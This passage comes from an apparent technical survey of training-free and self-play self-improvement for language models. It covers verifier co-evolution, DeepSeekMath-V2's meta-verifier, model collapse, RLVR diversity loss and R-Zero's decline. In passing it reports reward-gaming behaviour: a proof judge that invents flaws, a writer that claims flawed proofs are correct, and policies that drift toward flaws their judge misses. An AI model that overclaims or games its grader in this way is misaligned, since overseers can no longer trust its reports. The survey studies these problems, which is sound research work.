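*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. Its method tests whether a judge prefers an original answer to a copy with one property damaged, for example by deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim. Each judge's score is its accuracy on the kind of damage it detects worst, and a new judge can replace the current one only if it scores higher. Suppose one judge detects three kinds of damage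 95, 90 and 55 percent of the time and another detects them 80, 75 and 70 percent of the time. The first has the higher average, but the rule selects the second. This makes sense for a judge that will guide training, because a policy tends to drift towards the flaws its judge is worst at noticing.

Their own system rewrites the judging program and a store of advice for the policy, without changing any weights. Graders preferred its answers to direct ones in 59.0 percent of comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 57.2 percent with a 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from repairing the current answer, and updating the judge contributed less.

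### DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof judge that labels its own training data

In the studies described so far, an answer key or a frozen model supplied the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy directly on the scores of a judge that was itself improving. The policy wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which neither an answer key nor a proof checker can grade.

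DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained the judge on human labels. It collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs as sound (1), sound apart from minor errors (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). The judge read a proof, listed its flaws and gave a score, and it earned a higher reward the closer its score came to the expert's.

That reward still allowed the judge to give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the first judge's reports. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

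The proof writer then trained on the judge's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, because without such training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found mistakes. For a correctly formatted answer, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's score for its own proof, and $m$ the rating of its self-assessment. Suppose the judge gives a proof 0.5. A writer that admits the errors and describes them well earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims a perfect proof, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. Honest assessment therefore pays even when the proof has failed, but only as far as the judge can detect the errors.

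As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. The team produced labels automatically:

1. The judge examines each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every report of a flaw several times and confirms it by majority vote.
3. If enough reports with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score. If no flaw survives, it receives a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the data.

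This lets the judge improve without new human labels. Suppose it detects a subtle error in only 10 percent of readings. In 32 independent readings, it will detect the error at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97 percent. Training on the resulting label can teach it to find such an error in a single reading. The judge thus uses extra computation to become more skilled, much as a policy does in sharpening. The method also has the same kind of limit as sharpening. If the judge never detects an error, more readings won't help, and the proof enters the training data labeled as perfect.

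The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two training iterations, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks. The writer started each iteration from the judge's weights. From the second iteration on, the judge started from a model that combined writing and judging skills.

Mathematicians graded the final model's competition proofs, which makes the results much stronger evidence than a score from the system's own judge. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Reaching these scores took extensive computation at test time. For each problem, the model kept a pool of proofs, starting with 64, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. In a separate comparison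 without refinement, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but its own final judge graded those proofs.

The experts graded the finished system, so their grades show that training with an evolving judge can produce a very strong prover, but not whether later iterations brought larger gains than earlier ones or how much the automatic labels contributed. Wu and Raghunathan tried a related approach with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier and found little effect, but their model was much smaller and they did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

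### Kimi K2 and the transfer of judging skill

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, extends the idea to tasks with no answer key or proof to check. The Kimi team describes a training system in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing research reports. The system keeps updating the critic using the model's attempts at checkable tasks, such as maths and competition programming. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary by the blogger aakashkumarnain, the critic was first trained on preference data and ranks answers in pairs using several sets of rubrics, some written by human annotators.

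People therefore shape the critic's starting point and its criteria, and external checks keep correcting it. The design assumes that practice on checkable tasks makes the critic better at judging uncheckable ones. K2's overall performance cannot confirm this, because it also depends on the rest of K2's training.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, measured a simpler kind of transfer, between maths and code. They trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one on maths and one on code, to read several solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. In the results below, each version chose among eight answers written by the original model. The first three tests are maths competitions.

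| Training in selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Maths | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that judging skill transfers better from maths to code than from code to maths, but this is true only relative to what training in the target domain achieves. Maths training added 1.7 points in code, about 80 percent of the 2.1 points that code training added. Code training added an average of 4.7 points in maths, about a third of the 13.9 that maths training added, and nothing on the HMMT problems. In absolute terms, the transfer from code to maths was larger. The 80 percent figure is high mainly because code training helped so little even in code, which the researchers attribute partly to unit tests that pass faulty programs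 and fail sound ones.

Both domains have external checks, so the experiment offers only indirect support for K2's design. A critic that has learned to find errors in proofs and programs might be no better at telling whether an essay is dull. (Whether skill at solving problems carries over between domains is a separate question.)

The same study suggests that a judge can be weaker than the policy. The maths-trained selector was trained only on answers from a model of its own size. When it chose among eight answers from the larger Qwen3-8B on the HMMT problems, accuracy was 56.3 percent, compared with 46.3 percent without selection training. A perfect selector would have reached 56.7 percent. However, Qwen3-8B had not been trained against this selector, so it could not have learned which mistakes the selector would miss.

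### One round and several

Solid evidence shows that a judge can improve over one round, at least where answer keys exist. Chen et al. and Toshniwal et al. both measured the improvement against external checks. It is less certain how much a better judge then improves the unaided policy, since Wu and Raghunathan obtained most of their gain without a better judge.

Over several rounds, Kim and colleagues found a small advantage for a critic that kept training, and DeepSeek's judge continued through two iterations without new human labels. Both results support the idea that gains accumulate, but they compare finished systems, and compounding depends on how much each update of the judge contributed. The Self-Rewarding experiment tracked its judge from round to round, and the judge improved less in the second round than in the first.

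## Model collapse and the narrowing of outputs

Even a judge that improves every round can only choose among the answers the policy generates. If training makes those answers less varied, the judge has less to choose from with each round. At worst, the result is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated data.

### How repeated sampling loses rare answers

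Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers take an unusual approach. A sample of 100 answers has about a 37 percent chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing no example of it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the approach again.

The sample may also contain the approach two or three times, so its expected share stays at 1 percent. But once an approach drops to zero, it cannot return. If every round trains on 100 answers from the previous model, the probability that the approach has vanished is about 53 percent after two rounds and 73 percent after five. Larger samples protect it, but rarer ones can still disappear. An approach with a share of 0.01 percent has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000 answers.

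Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion*. They trained simple statistical models, image models and a language model, each on its predecessor's output. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, summarise the result as two stages, in which errors first build up and the model drifts from the true distribution, and rare events later disappear for good. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must keep adding fresh human data.

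### Replacing old data or adding to it

Those experiments discarded the old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep it, which is closer to how text accumulates on the internet.

They worked out the answer for linear regression. The true relationship is $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $T$ real data points. It then generates $T$ new labels, again with noise, for the next model to learn from. The first model's expected error is $E_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, and after $n$ models the error is

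$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

The first formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Each new dataset adds noise to the errors it inherits, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulate, the $i$-th dataset makes up only $1/i$ of the training data. Its noise therefore moves the estimate by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds about 1.64.

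Perhaps accumulation only helps because the dataset gets larger. In a third version the dataset grows at the same rate but contains nothing except the latest model's output. The error then grows with the sum of $1/i$, which is slow but has no limit. With $E_1 = 0.1$:

| Models trained | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
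| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, starting each round with an untrained model. The error on real test stories rose over the rounds when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Accumulating data only partly solved the problem for image models. Their error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

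In the regression setting, the hundredth model is still worse than the first. Keeping old data stops the error from growing, but nothing in the training loop makes the model more accurate.

### What a judge adds

A judge can provide that push by accepting good answers more often, which raises their expected share. Unfiltered sampling leaves the expected share of each kind of answer unchanged. But filtering can't bring back an approach that has vanished, and it can make the loss more likely. If 1 percent of answers use an approach and the judge accepts 80 percent of those, the chance that 100 samples leave the trainer with no example of it rises from 37 percent without filtering to 45 percent with it. The trainer has to draw more samples to make up for this.

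Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a loop with an imperfect judge, again in linear regression.

1. Estimate $w^*$ from a limited set of real data.
2. Generate synthetic labels from the estimate, with noise.
3. Show each one to a judge that has its own idea, $w_c$, of the true relationship. It accepts a label $y$ if $|y - x \cdot w_c|$ is below some tolerance, and it reveals nothing except yes or no.
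4. Discard the old data, estimate again from the accepted labels, and return to step 2.

The distance between $w_c$ and $w^*$ is the judge's bias. In the first round, filtering discards labels far from $w_c$, which removes much of the random error in the original estimate but also pulls the estimate towards $w_c$. The round helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias, provided enough accepted labels remain to keep the new sampling noise small. A rough judge can therefore improve a model trained on little data but harm one trained on a lot.

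Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate moves closer to $w_c$ in every round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted labels keeps growing, the estimate converges to $w_c$ regardless of the real data. A stricter judge makes it converge faster, but to the same value.

A simplified version shows the possible outcomes. Suppose there are unlimited synthetic data, and each round removes 30 percent of the remaining distance to $w_c$. If the starting estimate is unbiased with a squared error of 1, and the judge's bias is $\Delta$, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds is

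$$0.7^{2k} + (1 - 0.7^k)^2\,\Delta^2$$

| Round | No bias | Δ = 0.8 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 3.78 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 0.64 | 4.00 |

With the mildly biased judge, the model ends better than it began but is at its best in round 3. Even the badly biased judge improves the model in the first round. With a perfect judge, each round closes 70 percent as much distance as the one before, so $r$ is 0.7 and the gains do not compound.

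Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image generation. They trained a generator on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a judge rated most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score (lower is better) fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed. The successful loop mostly passed on what the judge had learned from real images, which is useful but isn't self-improvement.

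If the model judges its own outputs, the theory's prediction depends on whether judging draws on knowledge that answering does not. If $w_c$ is simply the current estimate, filtering adds no information. The generation-verification gap suggests that language models are often slightly better at judging answers than at writing them, in which case the loop should converge on the knowledge used in judging.

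Even an error-free judge can filter too strictly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied such a judge, also in linear regression. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the standard first reduced the error and then increased it, partly because few samples passed. When training updated all of them, strict filtering worked well if the model's answers varied enough. If the tolerance is half the size of the random variation in the answers, the leading contribution of the original error shrinks by a factor of about 16, and over repeated rounds it shrinks geometrically. With too little variation, the judge mostly accepts cases that the model already handled well. A training loop that makes the model's answers less varied therefore also makes the filter less effective.

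### Code models that review their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao tested self-review on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. Some runs did not filter the programs, and others used fixed checks, either that the program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the self-review runs, the model kept the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it, or the quarter for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

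The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, then on MBPP+. For fixed checks and self-review, it shows the version with the highest final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
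| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every run ended far below its starting point. Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification. They also prove that self-review becomes useless if the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write.

Their results support this conclusion only weakly. Self-review finished highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and the fixed checks did not prevent the decline either. Those checks were also very lenient. A program can compile and still give wrong answers, and no run filtered programs with unit tests for the task. Self-review did clearly fail to pick out programs that run in Qwen2.5-Coder's last round, where 32 percent of its selections ran successfully, compared with 33 percent without filtering and 90 percent with the compile check.

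Repeated rounds of training may not have been the main cause of the damage. Without a filter, about four fifths of SantaCoder's total drop on HumanEval+ came in the first round, as did about two thirds of StarCoder2's. That looks more like harm from a poor training recipe than errors building up over rounds. Adding 5 percent fresh, verified data did not help in the one comparison that included it. The results come from single training runs, so small differences between filters mean little.

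### Self-improvement reversal

A self-improvement loop with an accurate check usually avoids outright collapse, but the model's answers can still become less varied while its scores rise. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this "self-improvement reversal". They first trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reference solutions, then trained them for further rounds on their own answers, which were checked against the reference answers. They compared training on right answers only, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two.

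The accuracy of the first answer generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On grade-school maths, for example, Mistral-7B rose from 61.8 percent after the initial training to a peak of 72.8 percent. Wu and colleagues then used Mistral-7B to examine what caused the gains.

They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first model had missed, and let the first model try each of them up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mostly taught the model to pick answers it could already produce. (This is weaker evidence for the multiple-choice questions in the study. With five options, 64 random guesses almost always include the right one.)

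The models' answers, both the right ones and the wrong ones, became more similar in wording, meaning and equations with all three methods.

Results on unfamiliar problems were more mixed. After training on grade-school maths, the models took an algebra test with five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with two of the methods but rose with DPO. Wu and colleagues argue that the DPO gain came at the expense of harder problems, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But that gap can also widen when both levels improve, if the easiest improves proportionally more. For example, if accuracy goes from 40 to 50 percent on easy problems and from 10 to 11 percent on hard ones, the relative gap rises from 0.75 to 0.78.

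### Why a loss of variety stops the gains

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A policy that uses four approaches equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it uses one 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, its entropy is 0.24 bits. According to the entropy account of saturation, reinforcement learning gains accuracy by using up this variety, and progress stops when little is left.

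The update rule shows why. We saw that the ideal update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{s/\beta}$. If we write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$ and take a small step, the average reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d\lambda} = \operatorname{Var}(s)$$

so the policy learns from a problem only as far as its answers earn different rewards. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that problem. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50 percent, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1 or 99 percent.

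Two policies can have the same 50 percent accuracy but differ in how much they can learn. If one solves every problem half the time, it can learn from all of them. If the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it can't learn from any. Both have the same expected score on a test with one try per problem, but with many tries the first solves nearly everything, while the second still solves only half.

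This account explains why pass@k matters for later rounds even if users see only one answer, but it does not prove that lost variety causes the plateaus in experiments. Variance also disappears when a policy has learned to solve every problem, and a policy can settle on one way of wording its answers without losing any useful approach. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to restore variety at a plateau and see whether the gains resume.

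### The dispute over new abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued from pass@k results that RLVR adds no reasoning ability beyond the base model's. Trained models do better with one try, but base models catch up or pull ahead when both get hundreds of tries. Later experiments show the same pattern. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tests GRPO, the standard method, which compares each answer with the average for the same problem. The GRPO-trained model beats the base model with few tries, but the base model matches or passes it by 256 tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the decline as a loss of abilities the base model had, in which the trained model stops producing solutions that the base model found only occasionally.

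The main counterexample is ProRL, in which thousands of training steps raised pass@k at every k. If longer training explains the difference, Yue and colleagues measured the limits of short training runs.

A second reply is that pass@256 combines problems gained with problems lost. If a base model can solve 70 of 100 problems, and training adds 5 and loses 10, the total falls to 65 even though the model has learned to solve 5 new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates the two by examining the problems that the base model failed on all 256 tries, and finds that an appreciable share become solvable during ordinary RLVR.

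Some of those gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 tries in a row, which makes the problem look impossible for it. Given another 256 tries and no further training, the same model would have a 23 percent chance of solving the problem at least once.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty. When training used only problems that went unsolved in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the easiest problems tended to cause the largest declines. So the choice of training problems may determine whether RLVR widens or narrows what a model can do.

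Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers in the AIME, a maths competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of finding the right one within 256 tries. Base models give more varied answers, so they probably benefit more from lucky guesses. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would remove much of this advantage.

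*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated, but its experiments suggest a middle position. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. It also made the model's answers much more alike, with an average of 3.2 different openings among 16 answers to a problem, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

The researchers then let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice of token at only a few points. These answers were more varied than the trained model's and had a higher pass@256. Much of the narrowing therefore seems unnecessary for the accuracy gain. Sharpening also does not fully explain the gain, since a method that sharpens the base model's own probabilities did not consistently reproduce it. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two families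 of solutions, while the trained model checked for it.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) provides contrary evidence from inside the models. It concludes that RLVR changes a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding covers only one kind of reasoning, and a model could learn to combine existing steps in new ways without changing how it represents an error.

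As of late 2026, the claim that RLVR can never go beyond the base model looks too strong. Ordinary runs often narrow a model's range, but long training and a focus on hard problems can widen it. Even ProRL shows only that more training can add abilities, not whether each addition makes the next one easier.

### Why AI feedback makes narrowing harder to avoid

All the evidence for new abilities in this dispute comes from training with external checks. Suppose a policy finds the right answer to a hard problem once in a hundred tries. With an answer key, every accepted answer is right. With the judge from our earlier example, which accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, only 2.6 percent of accepted answers are right.

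A round of such training still helps a little, and if the judge's errors were random, five rounds would take the policy past 50 percent. But a judge may tend to reject unusual solutions, and then each round makes them rarer until the policy stops producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues suspected this when they saw pass@k fall at large k in models that judged their own answers.

The hard problems that seem best for widening a model's range are also the ones it mostly answers wrongly. Zhou's limit shows that a lenient judge can overstate accuracy the most on such problems. A developer could instead train on easier problems, where the judge is more reliable, but these caused the most narrowing in the overtraining experiments, even with accurate rewards. Drawing more samples and keeping earlier data both slow the loss of rare answers, but neither makes the judge accept good answers of a kind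 it has always rejected.

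## Models that set their own training problems

Repeated rounds also use up training problems. A policy learns nothing from a problem it solves on every try, so a fixed set becomes less useful after each round, however good the judge is. People write new problems slowly, so some developers let the model write them. Chen and colleagues call this self-play, meaning training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

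In a self-play system, a proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and a judge decides which attempts are right. One model can fill all three roles, and a program can sometimes replace the judge. Using the same model to write and solve problems could in principle make gains compound, because a model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at writing them.

### Problems of the right difficulty

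The proposer must be rewarded for writing problems that the solver can learn from. In this example, the solver tries each problem eight times, and the earlier update rule subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward. The last column shows the sum of the absolute values of the eight differences.

| Right answers out of 8 | Difference for each right answer | Difference for each wrong answer | Total |
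|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 |

Problems that the solver always or never gets right contribute nothing, and those it gets right half the time contribute most. (Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which flattens the curve but leaves its peak in the same place.)

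Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compare how different systems reward the proposer. If $p$ is the solver's success rate, R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, gives a reward of $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 for a problem solved half the time and 0 for one solved always or never. Absolute Zero, also from 2025, gives $1 - p$, or nothing if $p$ is zero. With eight tries, a problem solved once gets 0.875 and one solved four times gets 0.5, so this rule favours the hardest problems that the solver can solve at all. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives the highest reward for a success rate of 75 percent, arguing that such problems give a steadier training signal.

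### Absolute Zero: a program checks the answers

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses short computer programs as its problems, and one model both proposes and solves them.

1. The model looks at a few earlier examples and writes a new program with an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects code that fails, is unsafe or gives different outputs on different runs, and otherwise records the output.
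3. The solver then sees part of this record and has to supply the rest. In deduction it predicts the output from the program and input. In abduction it finds an input that produces a given output. In induction it writes a program that fits several inputs and outputs.
4. The interpreter checks the answers, and the model trains in both roles.

The interpreter thus serves as an external check. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 46.4 percent, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 49.2 to 52.7 percent. These are end-of-training scores, so they don't show whether the gains grew or shrank from round to round.

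### Why success in chess and Go does not carry over directly

*LongZero* (2026) traces the idea of learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing Go against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so the training signal is always correct. Every legal position is a valid problem, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. The purpose of practice is also obvious, since the program only has to become good at Go.

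Ordinary questions have no such rules, so a proposer can leave out a condition that the answer depends on, and the judge can mark a wrong answer as right. Even where an interpreter guarantees the answers, as in Absolute Zero, it does not check whether a program is worth studying, so the proposer could write thousands of valid programs that teach the solver nothing it needs.

### R-Zero: the solver's majority answer as the label

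R-Zero has no external check. Li, He and colleagues describe its procedure as follows.

1. Start with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver.
2. Freeze the solver and train the proposer. The solver answers each new question several times, and the share of answers that match the most common one takes the place of the success rate. The proposer earns most when this share is one half, and loses reward if the question is worded like others in the same batch.
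3. Freeze the proposer and have it write a large pool of questions. Keep those on which the solver's answers agree moderately, roughly 30 to 80 percent of the time.
4. Train the solver on these questions, with its own most common answer as the label, and return to step 2.

Later papers reran R-Zero for more rounds. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds and averaged the scores over seven maths benchmarks.

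| Study and model | Before training | After 3 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 (round 5) |
| Li, He and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 (round 5) |
| Li, Huang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 (round 10) |

After ten rounds, the model was far worse than before any training. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and started to decline in round 9. Rounds differ in length between studies, so round numbers are only roughly comparable.

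The size of the early gain is also uncertain. The first and third rows use the same model and benchmarks, and R-Zero reached the same score in both, but the gain was 6.5 points in one study and 2.9 in the other. Nearly half of the difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, on which the base model scored 38 percent in one study and 52 percent in the other. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect how the researchers prompted or graded the base model.

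### Why R-Zero declines

Using agreement to measure difficulty has a serious flaw, because defective questions can also produce disagreement. For example, the question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" has no single answer. If the solver treats the rectangle as a square in four of eight attempts and answers 25, but answers 24, 21 or 16 in the others, agreement is exactly one half. The proposer then receives the highest reward for a defective question, and the solver learns to treat rectangles as squares.

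Li, Huang and colleagues found that this kind of question came to dominate. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round 1 to 39.5 percent in round 5. Among the round-5 questions that passed the agreement filter, only 28 percent were valid, so the filter made the training data worse.

Another experiment tested whether invalid questions cause harm. Two training sets shared 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of those 507. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.9 percent, and the other finished at 46.5 percent, barely above the untrained model. This is better evidence that invalid questions cause harm than the decline itself, although it comes from one model.

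R-Zero's labels also failed, with the majority answer right on only 2 percent of the valid questions by round 10. This resembles the collapse described earlier that occurs when training rewards only agreement.

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. Mishra sorted questions into 128 groups by meaning. The untrained model's questions covered 89 groups, but R-Zero's covered only 65, and one group held 951 questions, almost all about when one polynomial is divisible by another. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compares wording. If 40 percent of a batch belongs to one type, the penalty should be 0.40. But Li, Huang and colleagues found that the most common type in round 5 was scattered over 22 clusters. Splitting 40 percent of a batch evenly across 22 clusters would reduce the penalty to about 0.02 per question.

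### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that self-play stalls when new data contain no additional structure that the model can learn. Their concept of learnable information depends on the learner. For data $X$, take every model $P$ that fits within a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation, and choose the one that minimises

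$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's own description, and the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. The learnable information is $|P|$ for the best model, and the rest looks random to that learner.

Good training problems lie between the trivial and the incomprehensible, as three files of 10,000 bits illustrate. A file of zeros needs a model of perhaps 30 bits, which leaves nothing unexplained. A file of coin tosses also needs only a tiny model, but all 10,000 bits remain unexplained. A file of worked arithmetic might need a model of 800 bits and leave 4,000 unexplained. Only the arithmetic file has much structure to learn. An encrypted copy of it would contain the same facts but look like coin tosses to a learner that cannot break the code.

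Setting a problem can be easier than solving it, which helps explain how a model can learn from problems it wrote itself. As in the earlier factoring example, a model can multiply two primes to set a problem and know the answer without being good at factoring. Liu and colleagues support this point with a theorem about functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient solver can reverse. The theorem therefore proves that a gap between setting and solving exists, but not that a solver can learn to close it.

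To estimate learnable information, they train an observer model on the data and record how many bits it needs to encode each token when the token first appears in training. They then subtract the number of bits it needs after training and add up the differences across tokens. A token that needs 5 bits at first and 2 after training contributes 3 bits to the total.

They ran two small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. In the first, different models wrote the tasks and solvers of different sizes served as observers. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained the most. As the solver got larger, the measured information rose and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data. In the second, they tracked learnable information over repeated self-play. It fluctuated sharply but did not rise steadily,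 while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

Liu and colleagues measured these results, but they only argued for their three conditions for continued progress. They did not build a system that meets the conditions and show that it keeps improving.

Results from other papers give some support to the first condition, that the proposer and judge must improve along with the solver. When Li, Huang and colleagues froze the judge that checks for invalid questions, the maths average was 49.9 percent, compared with 51.6 percent when the judge kept learning. Mishra started each round's proposer from the latest solver to pass on the solver's progress directly. On its own, this changed accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.6 to 79.1 percent. Adding it to a reward for variety changed accuracy from 80.5 to 81.0 percent. Both differences mean little because the sampling error on 500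 problems is nearly 2 points.

The second condition is that the model must gain parameters or reason for longer to absorb richer data. The first experiment fits this poorly, because learnable information fell once the solver passed a certain size. Liu and colleagues reply that extra capacity helps only when it comes with new kinds of problems.

The third is that the system must seek outside information suited to its current abilities. They think a fixed collection of documents would not be enough, because the model would eventually exhaust it. They acknowledge that this requires a model to identify gaps in its knowledge, which remains difficult, and that learnable information need not be useful. A model could learn the grammar of an invented language, for example, but this would not improve its maths.

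Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure to decide when to stop. They fit a small model to one round's data and check whether the next round's data are harder to predict. In their R-Zero run, the difference in difficulty reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The measure could help a developer stop before accuracy declines, but it measures only novelty, and random text would also be hard to predict.

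### What the remedies add

Researchers have tried to keep self-play going by controlling variety, by adding human examples or documents, and by checking the questions. The table compares each remedy with R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. The studies use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | What it adds | Final score (R-Zero's score) | Extra rounds of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
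| R-Diverse | Memory of earlier questions | 52.6 (49.1) | At least 2 |
| Prism, Mishra's system | Reward for neglected topics | 81.0 (79.6) | No count |
| R-Few | Up to 5% of a human dataset | 50.7 (48.2) | Later plateau, no count |
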